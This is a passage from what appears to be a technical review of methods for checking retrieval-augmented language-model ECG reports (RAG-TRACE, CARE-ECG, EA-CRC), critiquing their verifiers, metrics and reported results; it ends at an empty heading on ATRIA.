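One small study suggests that general medical text can improve a model's reading of an image. Kumar, Nandakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Angiographic Prediction of Coronary Physiology*, asked GPT-5.2 to estimate a pressure ratio in narrowed heart arteries from X-ray images and clinical notes. Adding guideline passages, which contained nothing about the patients, cut the average error from 0.064 to 0.029 and raised the correlation with the measured ratios from 0.21 to 0.83. Knowing the usual range of ratios could explain the smaller error but not, by itself, the higher correlation, so the passages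 may have changed how the model used the images or the notes. The study covered only 32 arteries, with one run per image in each condition. A comparable ECG experiment would measure a model's error on the PR interval with and without a retrieved passage about AV block.

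## Checking retrieved criteria against measurements: RAG-TRACE

An ECG report can cite a correct diagnostic criterion that the patient does not meet. Irankhah and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had language models write reports on 1,083 PTB-XL patients, with and without retrieved criteria, and checked each applied criterion against the patient's measurements.

The models received diagnoses from a separate classifier and measurements as text, so they did not have to read any waveforms. The study therefore tests whether a model attaches suitable criteria to a diagnosis, a narrower task than those set by Oh and colleagues or Xu and colleagues. Poor image quality can't explain a model's failure here, because the prompt included the PR interval.

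The criteria came from a library of 47 cards. A program can check 14 of them by comparing a number with a threshold, such as a PR interval of at least 200 ms. The other 33 have no numeric check, and some depend on facts an ECG doesn't contain, such as the thickness of the heart wall. Irankhah and colleagues built the library to expose this problem and acknowledge that it made failures more likely. A hospital with a better-chosen library should expect lower failure rates.

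### Untestable and disconfirmed criteria

A criterion is disconfirmed if it has a numeric check that the patient's measurements fail, and untestable if it has no numeric check. The main score treats both kinds as unsupported, and a report fails if it applies even one unsupported criterion.

In symbols, let Aᵢ be the set of criteria that the report on patient i applies. Let u(c, i) be 1 if criterion c has no numeric check or if patient i's measurements fail the check, and 0 otherwise. Then

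Fᵢ = the largest u(c, i) for any c in Aᵢ, or 0 if Aᵢ is empty,

and the failure rate for N patients is

(F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N) / N.

A report with one unsupported criterion counts the same as a report with five. A report that applies no criteria always passes, so a model can lower its failure rate by giving fewer reasons.

Other medical systems separate missing evidence from contrary evidence. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026), a study of screening patients for trials, uses one label for a criterion the patient doesn't meet and another for a record that lacks the necessary information. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compared statements in hospital summaries with patients' records and labelled them "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed".

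Clinicians find this sorting hard. Three of them labelled each statement in VeriFact's test set. On short claims from AI-written summaries, they agreed 88.5% of the time overall, but only 34.0% on claims that at least one of them had marked "not supported". The second figure overstates the disagreement because it leaves out claims that no one marked that way. When one of three clinicians dissents, one of the three pairs still agrees (33%), so 34.0% suggests that usually only one clinician had marked the claim "not supported". A fixed numeric rule avoids such disagreements, but only for criteria that include a number.

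### One patient, from retrieval to withdrawal

The invented 58-year-old from the first section has a PR interval of 224 ms, and his S wave in V1 and R wave in V5 add up to 2.7 mV. Suppose the classifier correctly reports a conduction disturbance but also reports hypertrophy. The keyword search does not use his measurements. It returns three cards, and the model applies all of them.

| Card | Sentence in the report | His measurement | Result of the check |
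|---|---|---|---|
| PR interval of at least 200 ms | "The PR interval of 224 ms meets the criterion for first-degree AV block." | 224 ms | Kept |
| Sokolow–Lyon sum of at least 3.5 mV | "The voltage sum meets the criterion for left ventricular hypertrophy." | 2.7 mV | Withdrawn as disconfirmed |
| Thickened heart wall | "Increased wall thickness supports hypertrophy." | None | Withdrawn as untestable |

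The draft fails because it contains two unsupported criteria. The verifier, a deterministic check, withdraws both, and the report then passes. But the report still gives hypertrophy as a diagnosis, now without a reason, because the verifier edits only the criteria. A missing reason is better than a false one and may prompt someone to look at the tracing again, but the man's diagnosis is no more accurate than before.

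The failed voltage check doesn't rule out hypertrophy either, because the Sokolow–Lyon criterion misses many cases. Zhou, Luo and Du (2026), in *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, trained a classifier on the measurements in PTB-XL+. It separated ECGs labelled as hypertrophy from normal ones with a score of 0.986 (where 0.5 is guessing), and the most influential feature was the duration of the T wave in V6. A cardiologist could therefore diagnose hypertrophy on good grounds that none of the three cards mentions.

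### How often reports failed

Most of the results concern GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI.

| Set-up | Reports with at least one unsupported criterion |
|---|---|
| Keyword retrieval from all 47 cards | 46.8% |
| Retrieval from the 14 testable cards only | 13.8% |
| Card identifier required for each criterion | 3.0% |
| Matched comparison, without cards | 17.4% |
| Matched comparison, with cards | 31.1% |

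The matched comparison is the best evidence that retrieval itself adds unsupported claims. Both sets of reports used the same instructions and output format, but only one set had cards. Retrieval raised the failure rate by 13.7 percentage points. It did not improve detection of hypertrophy, which the reports named in 62.6% of patients with that label, both with and without cards.

Even without cards, 17.4% of the reports failed, so GPT-4.1-mini also supplied unsupported criteria from memory. Researchers who examined only the reports with retrieval would have attributed every failure to the cards.

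The 46.8% figure depends more on the library. In the reports with keyword retrieval, GPT-4.1-mini applied criteria 965 times, and 639 of these applications (66%) had no numeric check, close to the 70% of cards without one. The comparison is rough because the search retrieves some cards more often than others, but it suggests that the model did little to filter out criteria it had no data for.

Restricting retrieval to testable cards removed most of the failures. The rest must be misapplied thresholds or criteria the model added itself. Requiring an identifier makes it harder for the model to add a criterion that has no card, which probably explains much of the further fall to 3.0%.

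The identifier rule may have led the reports to name fewer hypertrophy cases. In an earlier comparison that used the rule, reports written without cards named 77.2% of hypertrophy cases, and reports written with cards named 54.6%. But the reports without cards came from a different prompt, so retrieval and the identifier rule may not account for the whole difference.

### Relevant text without patient evidence

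Studies outside cardiology have also found that retrieval can make answers less accurate. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts assess answers to 200 medical questions. With retrieval, the share of answers that were factual fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Poor searches caused much of the trouble there. Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages contained information needed for the answer, and 31% of the questions had no such passage. Llama's statements were factual 94.0% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. The researchers then rewrote the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages. Compared with ordinary retrieval, this raised average accuracy on exam questions for all nine models they tested.

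A relevance filter would not solve the problem in the ECG reports. It would keep a card on wall thickness because wall thickness is relevant to hypertrophy, even though the patient's wall thickness is unknown.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied a similar gap in general question answering. They call retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. Strong models such as GPT-4o did well with sufficient text, but when the text was insufficient they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The card and the ECG together are insufficient to determine whether a patient meets the wall-thickness criterion. The model's explanation should therefore leave the criterion out or include a note that checking it requires a scan.

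### What the verifier removed

The verifier withdrew 647 of GPT-4.1-mini's 965 applications of criteria and kept 318.

| Outcome | Applications |
|---|---|
| Withdrawn, no numeric check | 639 |
| Withdrawn, measurements failed the check | 8 |
| Kept | 318 |

After this step the failure rate was zero by construction, because the verifier deletes exactly the criteria that make a report fail. It would be zero even if the measurements were wrong.

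The verifier used PTB-XL+ measurements from Marquette 12SL, a commercial program from GE Healthcare. To get independent evidence, Irankhah and colleagues repeated the numeric checks with PTB-XL+ measurements from Uni-G, a program developed at the University of Glasgow. Uni-G's values supported 269 of GPT-4.1-mini's applications, and the verifier had kept 268 of those.

This shows that the verifier rarely deletes a claim that a second set of measurements would support, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the deleted claims were true. Uni-G does not measure wall thickness or potassium, so it could assess at most eight of the 647 deleted claims. Deleting the other 639 was a decision about what belongs in a report. A clinician might reasonably prefer some of them marked "not assessed", since a potassium test could be useful.

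Uni-G's values supported 268 of the 318 applications that remained after the verifier ran. For the other 50, the values either failed the check or left it undecided.

The two programs are not fully independent. They start from the same recording, and according to Strodthoff, Mehari and colleagues (2023), in *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset*, both combine a patient's heartbeats into one typical beat and take most measurements from it. Their values had a correlation above 0.9 for most standard wave heights and intervals in individual leads, so close agreement on the checks is partly to be expected.

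High correlation can also hide a consistent difference. If one program always measured the PR interval as 10 ms longer than the other, the correlation would be perfect. But a patient measured at 195 ms by one program would be at 205 ms on the other, and would meet a 200 ms criterion on only one of them. Comparing pass and fail decisions, as Irankhah and colleagues did, is therefore more informative than comparing the measurements alone.

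### A model that misapplied the numbers

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made a different kind of mistake. It was given the measurements and the thresholds but often stated that a patient met a criterion when the measurements did not satisfy it. The 12SL measurements disconfirmed 211 of its applications of criteria, compared with eight of GPT-4.1-mini's.

Of the 211 applications that the verifier removed, 203 also failed when checked against Uni-G's values. By this standard, the verifier wrongly removed only eight of the 282 applications that Uni-G's values supported. The share of Qwen3-8B's criteria that failed against Uni-G's values dropped from 20.8% before verification to 4.7% afterwards.

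That fall is the strongest evidence for the verifier, because the deletions did not use Uni-G's values and so did not guarantee a lower rate. The remaining 4.7% is also more believable than a rate of zero. It reflects cases in which the two programs' measurements of the same patient differed enough to change the verdict.

The verifier therefore corrected many wrong comparisons by Qwen3-8B, but for GPT-4.1-mini it mostly removed criteria that could not be checked against the measurements. The researchers could also have removed those criteria by taking the 33 cards out of the library. A stronger model may need little help comparing 2.7 and 3.5, but it could still cite an uncheckable criterion such as wall thickness if its instructions allow that.

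### Checking before the model writes

The verifier works on a finished draft. Irankhah and colleagues suggest that future systems could also take the measurements into account during retrieval, so that a card the patient doesn't meet never reaches the prompt. (EA-CRC and ATRIA, two other rule-based systems, restrict what a report may say.)

VerClin, a system for written medical conversations, already does something similar. Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*. VerClin turns each guideline into a logical condition and compares it with the facts of the case. Fixed rules determine whether the facts establish the condition, contradict it, do both, or leave it unknown. VerClin keeps a guideline only if the facts establish at least one of the conditions that trigger it and none of its exclusions.

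When Fan and colleagues relied on the fixed rules alone, many guidelines stayed unresolved, and VerClin scored 65.6 on HealthBench Professional, a set of conversations between clinicians and chatbots. Ordinary retrieval scored 69.9. VerClin's score was 74.2 when a language model could also judge the unknown conditions from quoted evidence. A purely rule-based check can thus be too strict for free text, where the evidence may be worded in ways the rules don't recognise.

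VerClin's scores call for some caution because its guidelines came from the marking schemes of a related test, and the researchers had corrected the system using its failures on the tests they report. VerClin also doesn't check the final answer, so the model can still add an unsupported claim even when it receives only suitable guidelines. A careful ECG system would need to check both the retrieved guidelines and the final answer.

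### Passing a check and matching a cardiologist

Only 27.5% of the criteria that passed the verifier matched a statement by the cardiologist who had labelled the ECG, but PTB-XL's labels can't show that most of these criteria were wrong.

Cardiologists don't write down every threshold a patient meets. Strodthoff and colleagues compared cardiologists' labels with the statements 12SL produced for the same recordings.

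| Finding | Recordings with the cardiologists' label | Recordings with the 12SL statement |
|---|---|---|
| Long QT interval | 117 | 636 |
| First-degree AV block | 793 | 1,240 |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 2,132 | 1,256 |

Across 94 findings and diagnoses, the median correlation between the two sources was 0.45. For long QT, the program may have measured some intervals wrongly, and the cardiologists may have ignored slight prolongation or used a higher limit. In either case, the criterion would pass the numeric check but have no matching label.

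The labels were checked less than the phrase "human-validated" might suggest. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020), in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, explain that some reports began as the ECG machine's interpretation. Second readers checked the first reading rather than interpreting the ECG independently, so Wagner and colleagues consider it reasonable to claim only one human validation per recording.

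Irankhah and colleagues also classed 174 of GPT-4.1-mini's 326 applications with a numeric check as supported, 150 as indeterminate and two as refuted. Therefore, at least 144 of the 318 applications that remained after verification were not classed as supported.

The finer sorting matched the cardiologists' labels more closely. Among criteria with a directly corresponding label, that label was present for 34.8% of the supported applications and 12.0% of the indeterminate ones. This exploratory analysis suggests a verifier that can only keep or withdraw claims will keep many that should be worded more weakly.

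### Retrieval and the diagnoses

The verifier never edits a diagnosis, so it left the rate of wrong diagnoses unchanged. Retrieval could change diagnoses, because after reading the cards a model may accept or drop the classifier's suggestions. The effect of retrieval varied between models. The table gives the share of reports that affirmed at least one broad diagnosis missing from the cardiologists' labels.

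| Model | Patients | Without retrieval | With keyword retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1,083 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| MedGemma 4B | 850 | 28.5% | 25.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,083 | 17.3% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 112 | 18.8% | 21.4% |

Retrieval lowered the rate for two models and raised it for Gemma 3. DeepSeek's increase could be due to chance, because only 112 of its patients had usable reports in both conditions. A lower rate is not always an improvement, because a model that affirms fewer diagnoses will affirm fewer false ones but also miss more true ones.

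This trade-off was slight with GPT-4.1-mini. In a comparison where only the reports with cards could list criteria, the share of reports with a false diagnosis fell from 17.5% without cards to 16.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Missed diagnoses rose from 312 to 337.

In the same comparison, the share of hypertrophy cases that the reports named fell from 61.7% to 51.4%, a difference of 11 patients. Irankhah and colleagues read those reports and found that six of the 11 came from a scoring error. The reports without cards had mentioned hypertension (high blood pressure), and the scoring had counted it as hypertrophy. Without those six, the fall would be about five percentage points.

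The remaining discrepancies came from wording that a simple text rule handles badly, such as a hedged diagnosis, a denial that the voltage criteria were met, or a diagnosis endorsed outside the report's diagnosis section. The researchers had fixed their rule for recognising affirmed diagnoses in advance, and it also missed some. They tried a more careful analysis that took the labels into account, but had to exclude 138 sentences on which the judges disagreed. No clinician reviewed the generated reports, so the diagnostic scores are less certain than the numeric checks on the criteria.

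## A verifier that regenerates risky explanations: CARE-ECG

RAG-TRACE's verifier deletes individual criteria and leaves the rest of the report unchanged. In *CARE-ECG*, when the score indicates that a draft explanation is risky, the system discards the whole draft and writes a new one from retrieved text.

The motivating example for CARE-ECG is a false diagnosis of ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI). Several conditions other than a heart attack can also raise the ST segment. In the example, a typical ECG language model diagnoses a STEMI in a patient with one of these conditions and cites reciprocal ST depression that is not on the ECG. Real reciprocal depression helps doctors distinguish an infarction from these other conditions, so the invented finding makes the wrong diagnosis look well supported. CARE-ECG is instead meant to detect the ST segment's concave shape, which points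 away from infarction.

The example is only a diagram, not based on any patient, recording or named model. The results include no separate score for STEMI or conditions that mimic it, so they can't show whether CARE-ECG avoids this mistake.

The developers also state that false waveform findings and misapplied thresholds appear especially under targeted questioning. They cite Perzhilla, Siyoucef and colleagues (2025), in *In-Situ Dehydration Monitoring via a Stable Diffusion-Aided Single-Lead ECG IoMT*, who tried to detect dehydration in 65 people. The abstract reports that language models misread the ECGs and hallucinated, but it does not mention targeted questioning. For a similar claim about expert-level questions, they cite Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *HealthQ*, who tested how well models question simulated patients, not how well they answer questions about ECGs. The claim may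 still be right. Felizzi and colleagues' model, which reported tall R waves after being told about an invented consensus, is better evidence for it than either citation.

### From voltages to diagnosis probabilities

CARE-ECG's encoder compresses the 60,000 voltages in a recording into a short list of numbers called latent factors. A second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the recording from those factors. Training maximises

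E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where x is the recording and z the factors. The first term rises as the decoder rebuilds the recording more accurately. The second is a penalty that keeps the factors close to a simple distribution in which they are independent of one another.

The program then sorts each factor into bins, such as low, middle and high, that hold equal numbers of recordings. A Bayesian network links these bins to diagnoses. It has a diagram of which variables depend on which, and a table of probabilities for each variable. The developers start with links based on known clinical relationships, and a search procedure then adjusts these links to fit the data. Given a patient's bins, the network calculates the probability of each diagnosis and ranks the factors that contributed most.

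The developers call the network causal but advise caution about the word. Some links may reflect quirks of the dataset or the binning rather than causes.

### A latent factor is not a measured interval

The training formula does not include the PR interval, QRS duration or any other standard measurement. The developers acknowledge that a single factor may mix the shape of a wave with noise, lead placement or heart rate. Their diagram includes a factor for concave ST segments, but they describe no step for establishing which factor, if any, represents that shape.

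Even a factor that tracked the PR interval perfectly would lose information in the bins. Suppose that 5% of patients have a PR interval above 200 ms and that there are three equal bins. All of these patients fall in the top bin, but that bin holds a third of all patients, so only

0.05 / 0.333 = 15%

of the people in it have a long PR interval. The invented 58-year-old from the first section, at 224 ms, would share the label "high" with many people whose interval is normal. Twenty bins would solve the problem in this example, because the top one would then hold exactly the 5% with a long interval. The developers don't report how many bins they used, though their examples use the labels "high" and "mid".

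### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the diagnosis to change. CARE-ECG moves one factor to another bin, recalculates the probabilities and looks for the smallest change that makes a chosen alternative the most likely diagnosis. For the 58-year-old, it might find that moving one factor from "high" to "mid" changes the most likely diagnosis from first-degree AV block to normal.

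That would show which factor the network's answer depends on, but not that his PR interval is long, since a network relying on a wrong factor can produce an equally neat counterfactual.

One of the developers' examples asks whether a shorter QT interval would lower the risk of infarction. A doctor would understand this as a question about the heart, but the calculation measures how the network responds when one bin changes and the others stay fixed. In a patient, a change in heart rate also changes the QT interval. The developers accept that these edits test the model's sensitivity and do not predict the effect of a treatment.

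### Retrieval and the three agents

The search library contains guideline statements, textbook excerpts and descriptions of standard ECG codes. Before searching, the program adds terms for the leading factors and the likely diagnoses to the clinician's question. These terms tie the search more closely to the recording than ordinary textbook retrieval, which uses only the question. They also carry the network's mistakes into the search. If the network wrongly rates STEMI as likely, the search will tend to fetch criteria for STEMI, such as reciprocal ST depression.

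Three agents do the remaining work. The History Agent compares the new ECG with the patient's earlier ones. If there are none, it uses similar ECGs instead, so the "change over time" may be a difference between recordings from different people. This would usually happen in PTB-XL, where most patients have one recording. The Diagnosis Agent combines the network's probabilities with the counterfactuals, and the Response Agent writes the explanation.

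In the published prompt, the Response Agent receives the question, a list of leading factors and a numbered list of retrieved facts that it must cite. The prompt has no field for voltages or measured intervals. The agent could therefore write "the PR interval is 224 ms" only if one of those inputs happened to contain the number or it made the number up.

### What the risk score counts

The verifier calculates a hallucination-risk score:

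HR = 1 − (retrieved facts that appear in the explanation) / (all retrieved facts).

A fact counts as present if the explanation contains a close enough match to its wording. If the score exceeds 0.5, the Response Agent writes a new explanation without the list of factors, and the system adds a note that it used this fallback.

Suppose the search for the 58-year-old returns five correct facts about first-degree AV block, including the 200 ms threshold.

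| Draft explanation | Facts repeated | False findings | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the facts, plus "There is ST elevation in V2" | 4 of 5 | 1 | 0.2 | Kept |
| "His PR interval is above 200 ms, which indicates first-degree AV block" | 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.8 | Discarded |
| All five facts, plus five invented findings | 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 | Kept |

The only draft without a false finding scores too low to be accepted. The score measures how much of the retrieved text the explanation covers, not whether the waveform supports the explanation. False findings do not lower the score, because the formula does not count the claims in the explanation. Short answers score poorly because, with five retrieved facts, a draft has to repeat at least three to be accepted, even if some of the five are irrelevant.

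In the STEMI example, the invented ST depression could lower the risk score. If one retrieved fact is "reciprocal ST depression supports a diagnosis of STEMI", a draft that invents this finding is more likely to match the fact, and a match lowers the score.

Loose matching may also let wrong thresholds through. "PR interval above 200 ms" and "PR interval above 120 ms" differ in only two of 24 characters. CARE-ECG doesn't specify how close a match must be, so it is unclear whether the verifier would reject the wrong threshold.

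The fallback has a related weakness because it removes the factors, the prompt's most direct link to the patient's recording. That leaves the question and the retrieved text, which the recording influenced only through the search. The new explanation might describe AV block accurately but contain nothing specific to this man's ECG. The published procedure also includes no check of the new explanation.

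### What a claim-by-claim score would need

A better score would start by dividing by the number of claims in the explanation. Khatibi, Wang and Rahmani (2025), in *CDF-RAG*, had already done this in an earlier system for general and medical questions, and all three also worked on CARE-ECG. Their formula is

1 − (claims found in the retrieved text) / (claims in the answer).

By this formula, the draft with five facts and five inventions scores 0.5 instead of 0. The short correct draft scores 0 if the whole sentence counts as one claim that matches the text.

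Changing the denominator is not enough, because the evidence is still the retrieved text, which doesn't include the patient's measurements. A strict check would therefore flag a correct PR interval as a hallucination, but could pass an invented reciprocal depression if the text mentions that sign.

A stated finding therefore needs support from the recording, and a stated threshold needs support from a guideline. The generated code in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* tests findings against the recording. Claims that cannot be tested against either source need a separate verdict. *ATRIA* (2026) describes a reviewer that checks statements one at a time and flags those that the system's earlier analysis does not support.

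The checker's own error rate also matters. In the guideline-checking system that Masimov and colleagues built, only about half of the flagged claims were real errors, and two independent verifiers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.505). Correction was still worthwhile, since only 32 final answers kept a confirmed error, though that count excludes errors the verifier missed.

CARE-ECG plans to calculate intervals and ST levels directly and to have clinicians grade the evidence. These additions would address the main fault in the current score.

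### Higher scores than three other systems

The developers compared CARE-ECG with ECG-Chat, anyECG-Chat and Q-HEART (*Q-Heart*, 2025), an ECG model that retrieves similar cases. These are the results with GPT-4 as the language model.

| System | Accuracy, Expert-ECG-QA | Accuracy, PTB-XL | Hallucination rate, Expert-ECG-QA | Hallucination rate, PTB-XL | Hallucination rate, MIMIC-IV-ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
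| CARE-ECG | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| ECG-Chat | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Q-HEART | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| anyECG-Chat | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

CARE-ECG also ranked first with Llama 3 8B, a much smaller open model. Its accuracy was 0.77 on Expert-ECG-QA and 0.70 on PTB-XL, and its hallucination rate was 0.08 or 0.09 on each dataset.

The CARE-ECG paper doesn't explain how the other systems were adapted to run on GPT-4. ECG-Chat and Q-HEART feed an encoded signal into their own language models, and outside researchers can't connect an encoder to GPT-4 in that way. The baseline scores may therefore not represent the original systems.

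The CARE-ECG paper gives the sizes of the full collections, such as 47,211 question-and-answer pairs in Expert-ECG-QA, but not the number of cases tested or any margins of error. With 100 test questions, an accuracy of 0.84 would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, which is nearly the whole lead over ECG-Chat. With 1,000 questions, it would be uncertain by about 2 points.

The questions themselves also make the 0.84 hard to interpret. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2025), who introduced the set in *ECG-Expert-QA*, used language models to write the questions and answers. Many are based on written reports from MIMIC-IV-ECG, and some concern treatment, prognosis or patients' rights. The counterfactual questions change details such as drug doses rather than waveforms. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a system can defend a finding in a particular lead.

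The paper that introduced the question set scored answers by shared wording and with a model judge, and did not report accuracy. CARE-ECG lists "exact match" among its measures, but exact matches must be rare because the reference answers are often whole paragraphs. On the set's complex diagnosis questions, GPT-4o scored only 0.31 for shared wording, where 1 means identical text. CARE-ECG must have used a more lenient rule to reach 0.84, but it doesn't describe one.

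For PTB-XL, a program searched each explanation for keywords and converted them into standard ECG codes. This tests the diagnosis but not the reasons given for it. MIMIC-IV-ECG has no accuracy score because the developers found no labels they could match directly to free text.

One of the other measures favours CARE-ECG by design. Causal retrieval coverage records whether an explanation mentions the leading factors from the causal network. CARE-ECG scored 0.96 on Expert-ECG-QA and ECG-Chat 0.83, but CARE-ECG's prompt contains a list of those factors. (Khatibi and colleagues used the same name in their earlier system for the share of retrieved items that lie on a verified causal path, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.)

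### Whether the verifier itself helped

The developers added the components one at a time and tested each version on Expert-ECG-QA. The F1 and coverage columns are for GPT-4.

| Version | Hallucination rate, GPT-4 | Hallucination rate, Llama 3 8B | F1 | Causal retrieval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent factors only | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| With the causal network | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
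| With retrieval | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| With the verifier and fallback | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| With counterfactuals | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The third and fourth versions differ only in the verifier and its fallback, so comparing them partly isolates the verifier's effect. The hallucination rate is 0.03 lower in the fourth version with either language model. The developers call this the sharpest drop, but adding the causal network also lowered the rate by 0.03 with both models. The verifier's effect is larger only in relative terms. With GPT-4, the rate fell by 38% when the verifier was added and by 23% when the causal network was added.

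A bigger concern is that the reported rate may measure how many retrieved facts an explanation leaves out, rather than how many false findings it contains. CARE-ECG gives only one formula, for the risk score, and uses the abbreviation HR for both that score and the reported rate. If the two are the same, a rate of 0.05 means the explanations repeated 95% of the retrieved facts on average. The verifier rewrites drafts that score badly on this measure, with a prompt that focuses on the retrieved facts, so the average should improve even if the number of false waveform findings stays the same.

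The formula can't account for the first two versions in the table, though, because they retrieve nothing and their risk score would require dividing by zero. The developers must have compared those explanations with other facts or used a different measure.

The rise in coverage from 0.91 to 0.96 is also odd. If the rate is the average risk score, an average of 0.08 means that at most about one draft in six could have exceeded 0.5 and triggered the fallback. Each rewritten explanation would then have to gain about 0.3 in coverage on average, yet the fallback removes the list of factors that this measure is based on. The retrieved text may have mentioned the same factors, but the developers don't discuss this or report how often the fallback ran.

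Which version of CARE-ECG produced the main results is unclear. With GPT-4, the main scores on Expert-ECG-QA, including an F1 of 0.83 and a hallucination rate of 0.05, match those of the version without counterfactuals, although the developers label the next version "full". With Llama 3 8B, the main hallucination rate of 0.08 also matches the version without counterfactuals, but the main F1 is 0.76, compared with 0.80 for that version.

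A more convincing test would take fairly little extra work, because CARE-ECG already logs the text from before and after each fallback. Cardiologists could compare both versions with the tracing, without knowing which came first, and count the false findings in each. They would also need to check a sample of the drafts that passed, since a draft full of retrieved facts can contain an invented ST elevation without triggering the fallback.

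## Restricting what a report may say: EA-CRC and ATRIA

Irankhah and colleagues' verifier checks a report only after the model has written it, whereas EA-CRC and ATRIA determine the evidence before writing begins. EA-CRC gives the language model a closed list of diagnoses. ATRIA stores its analysis results in a record called a manifest, and a reviewer compares the draft with it.

### Choosing how many findings to miss

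In *Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues start with a neural network that gives a probability for each of 23 diagnostic labels in PTB-XL, such as "normal", inferior infarction and AV block. The system needs a cut-off to turn these probabilities into a list, which will be long if the cut-off is low and miss true diagnoses if it is high.

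Conformal risk control is a statistical method for setting that cut-off. The user first picks a tolerated rate of missed findings, such as 10%. For one patient, the miss rate is the share of true labels that the list leaves out, so a list with three of a patient's four labels has a miss rate of 25%. The program then tries different cut-offs on held-out recordings, which the network did not train on, and keeps the highest one that satisfies

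(n × average miss rate + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ tolerated rate,

where n is the number of held-out recordings. The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the list for the next patient misses everything. With 2,000 recordings and a 10% tolerance, the average miss rate can be at most 9.96%. With only 50 recordings it can be at most 8.2%.

A new patient's list then contains every diagnosis whose probability reaches the cut-off. On average, the lists should miss no more than the tolerated share of findings if new patients resemble the held-out ones.

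### Support from similar ECGs

EA-CRC, short for evidence-augmented conformal risk control, also looks up the ten most similar training recordings. Each diagnosis gets a support score s, which rises with the number of neighbours that have the diagnosis and with their similarity to the new ECG. The program combines s with the network's probability p:

(1 − p) + 0.8 × (1 − s).

A diagnosis goes on the list if this total is low enough, and the held-out recordings again set the limit.

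In the published case, the patient had four reference labels: anterior infarction, complete right bundle branch block, a block in one division of the left branch, and AV block. On its own, the network listed seven diagnoses, including both complete and incomplete right bundle branch block, which exclude each other. Filtering by neighbour support removed the incomplete block and a right ventricular hypertrophy. It kept all four reference labels, but also a lateral infarction that was not among them and that only one of the ten neighbours had.

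Neighbours can also add a diagnosis. If five close neighbours have a diagnosis, it goes on the list even if the network gives it a probability of zero, because a diagnosis with a support of 0.4 scores at most 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.48, which was the limit in this case. The same network determines which recordings count as similar, so such a strong disagreement is probably rare, and the neighbours are not independent evidence.

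| Tolerated miss rate | Miss rate on the test set | Diagnoses listed per ECG | Listed diagnoses that match a reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 4.17 | About 31% |
| 10% | 10.2% | 2.86 | About 42% |
| 20% | 19.7% | 1.91 | About 56% |

The last column is an estimate from the published F1 scores, list lengths and label counts. The test ECGs have about 1.4 reference labels each, so at a 10% tolerance the average list includes about 1.6 diagnoses that the cardiologists did not record.

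Neighbour support made little difference. At the 10% tolerance it shortened the average list from 2.92 to 2.86 diagnoses and raised the F1 score from 0.568 to 0.574. At 5% it made the list slightly longer.

A list with extra candidate diagnoses can still help a doctor. Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, found that sets of possible diagnoses made cardiologists more accurate, by about half a standard deviation on complex cases. But the cardiologists in that study knew they were choosing among candidates. A fluent report that presents every candidate as a finding would mislead its reader.

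### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits an average over all patients, so the miss rate for a particular disease can be much higher. The test set of about 2,200 ECGs includes eight with Wolff–Parkinson–White pattern, a sign of an extra conduction pathway. Missing all eight would raise the average by less than 0.4 percentage points.

"Normal" also counts as a finding, and about 44% of the test ECGs have that label. If the lists left out "normal" for only 2% of those patients, they could miss 16% of the findings in the other patients and still average a 10% miss rate. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that missing an acute problem is worse than missing a vague ST change, and leave separate targets for each diagnosis to future work.

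They also chose the weight of 0.8 on the same held-out recordings that set the cut-off. This weakens the formal guarantee slightly, though the test results stayed close to the targets.

The guarantee does not cover false diagnoses. *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data* uses related mathematics to address this opposite error, limiting the proportion of wrong facts among those accepted from health records. An ECG report would need limits on both kinds of error.

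### Two fixed rules for the prose

A program first writes a plain base report that names the listed diagnoses and contains no measurements. Phi-3-mini, a small language model, then rewrites it in at most eight lines. A deterministic check rejects the rewrite if it names a diagnosis outside the list or contains anything that looks like a measurement. The model then gets one more attempt with stricter instructions. If the second attempt also fails the check, the system uses the base report.

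These rules do not cover descriptive findings. A statement such as "The P waves are notched" can pass because it is neither a diagnosis nor a measurement. Phi-3-mini never receives the waveform, so it would have to invent any such detail.

The labels are also broad. One label covers first-, second- and third-degree AV block. If the list for the invented 58-year-old from the first section contained that label, a report of third-degree block might pass, although he has the mildest form.

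Pham and colleagues report measurements only for the lists. They did not test the prose for false findings or report how often the check rejected a draft.

### ATRIA's manifest and reviewer

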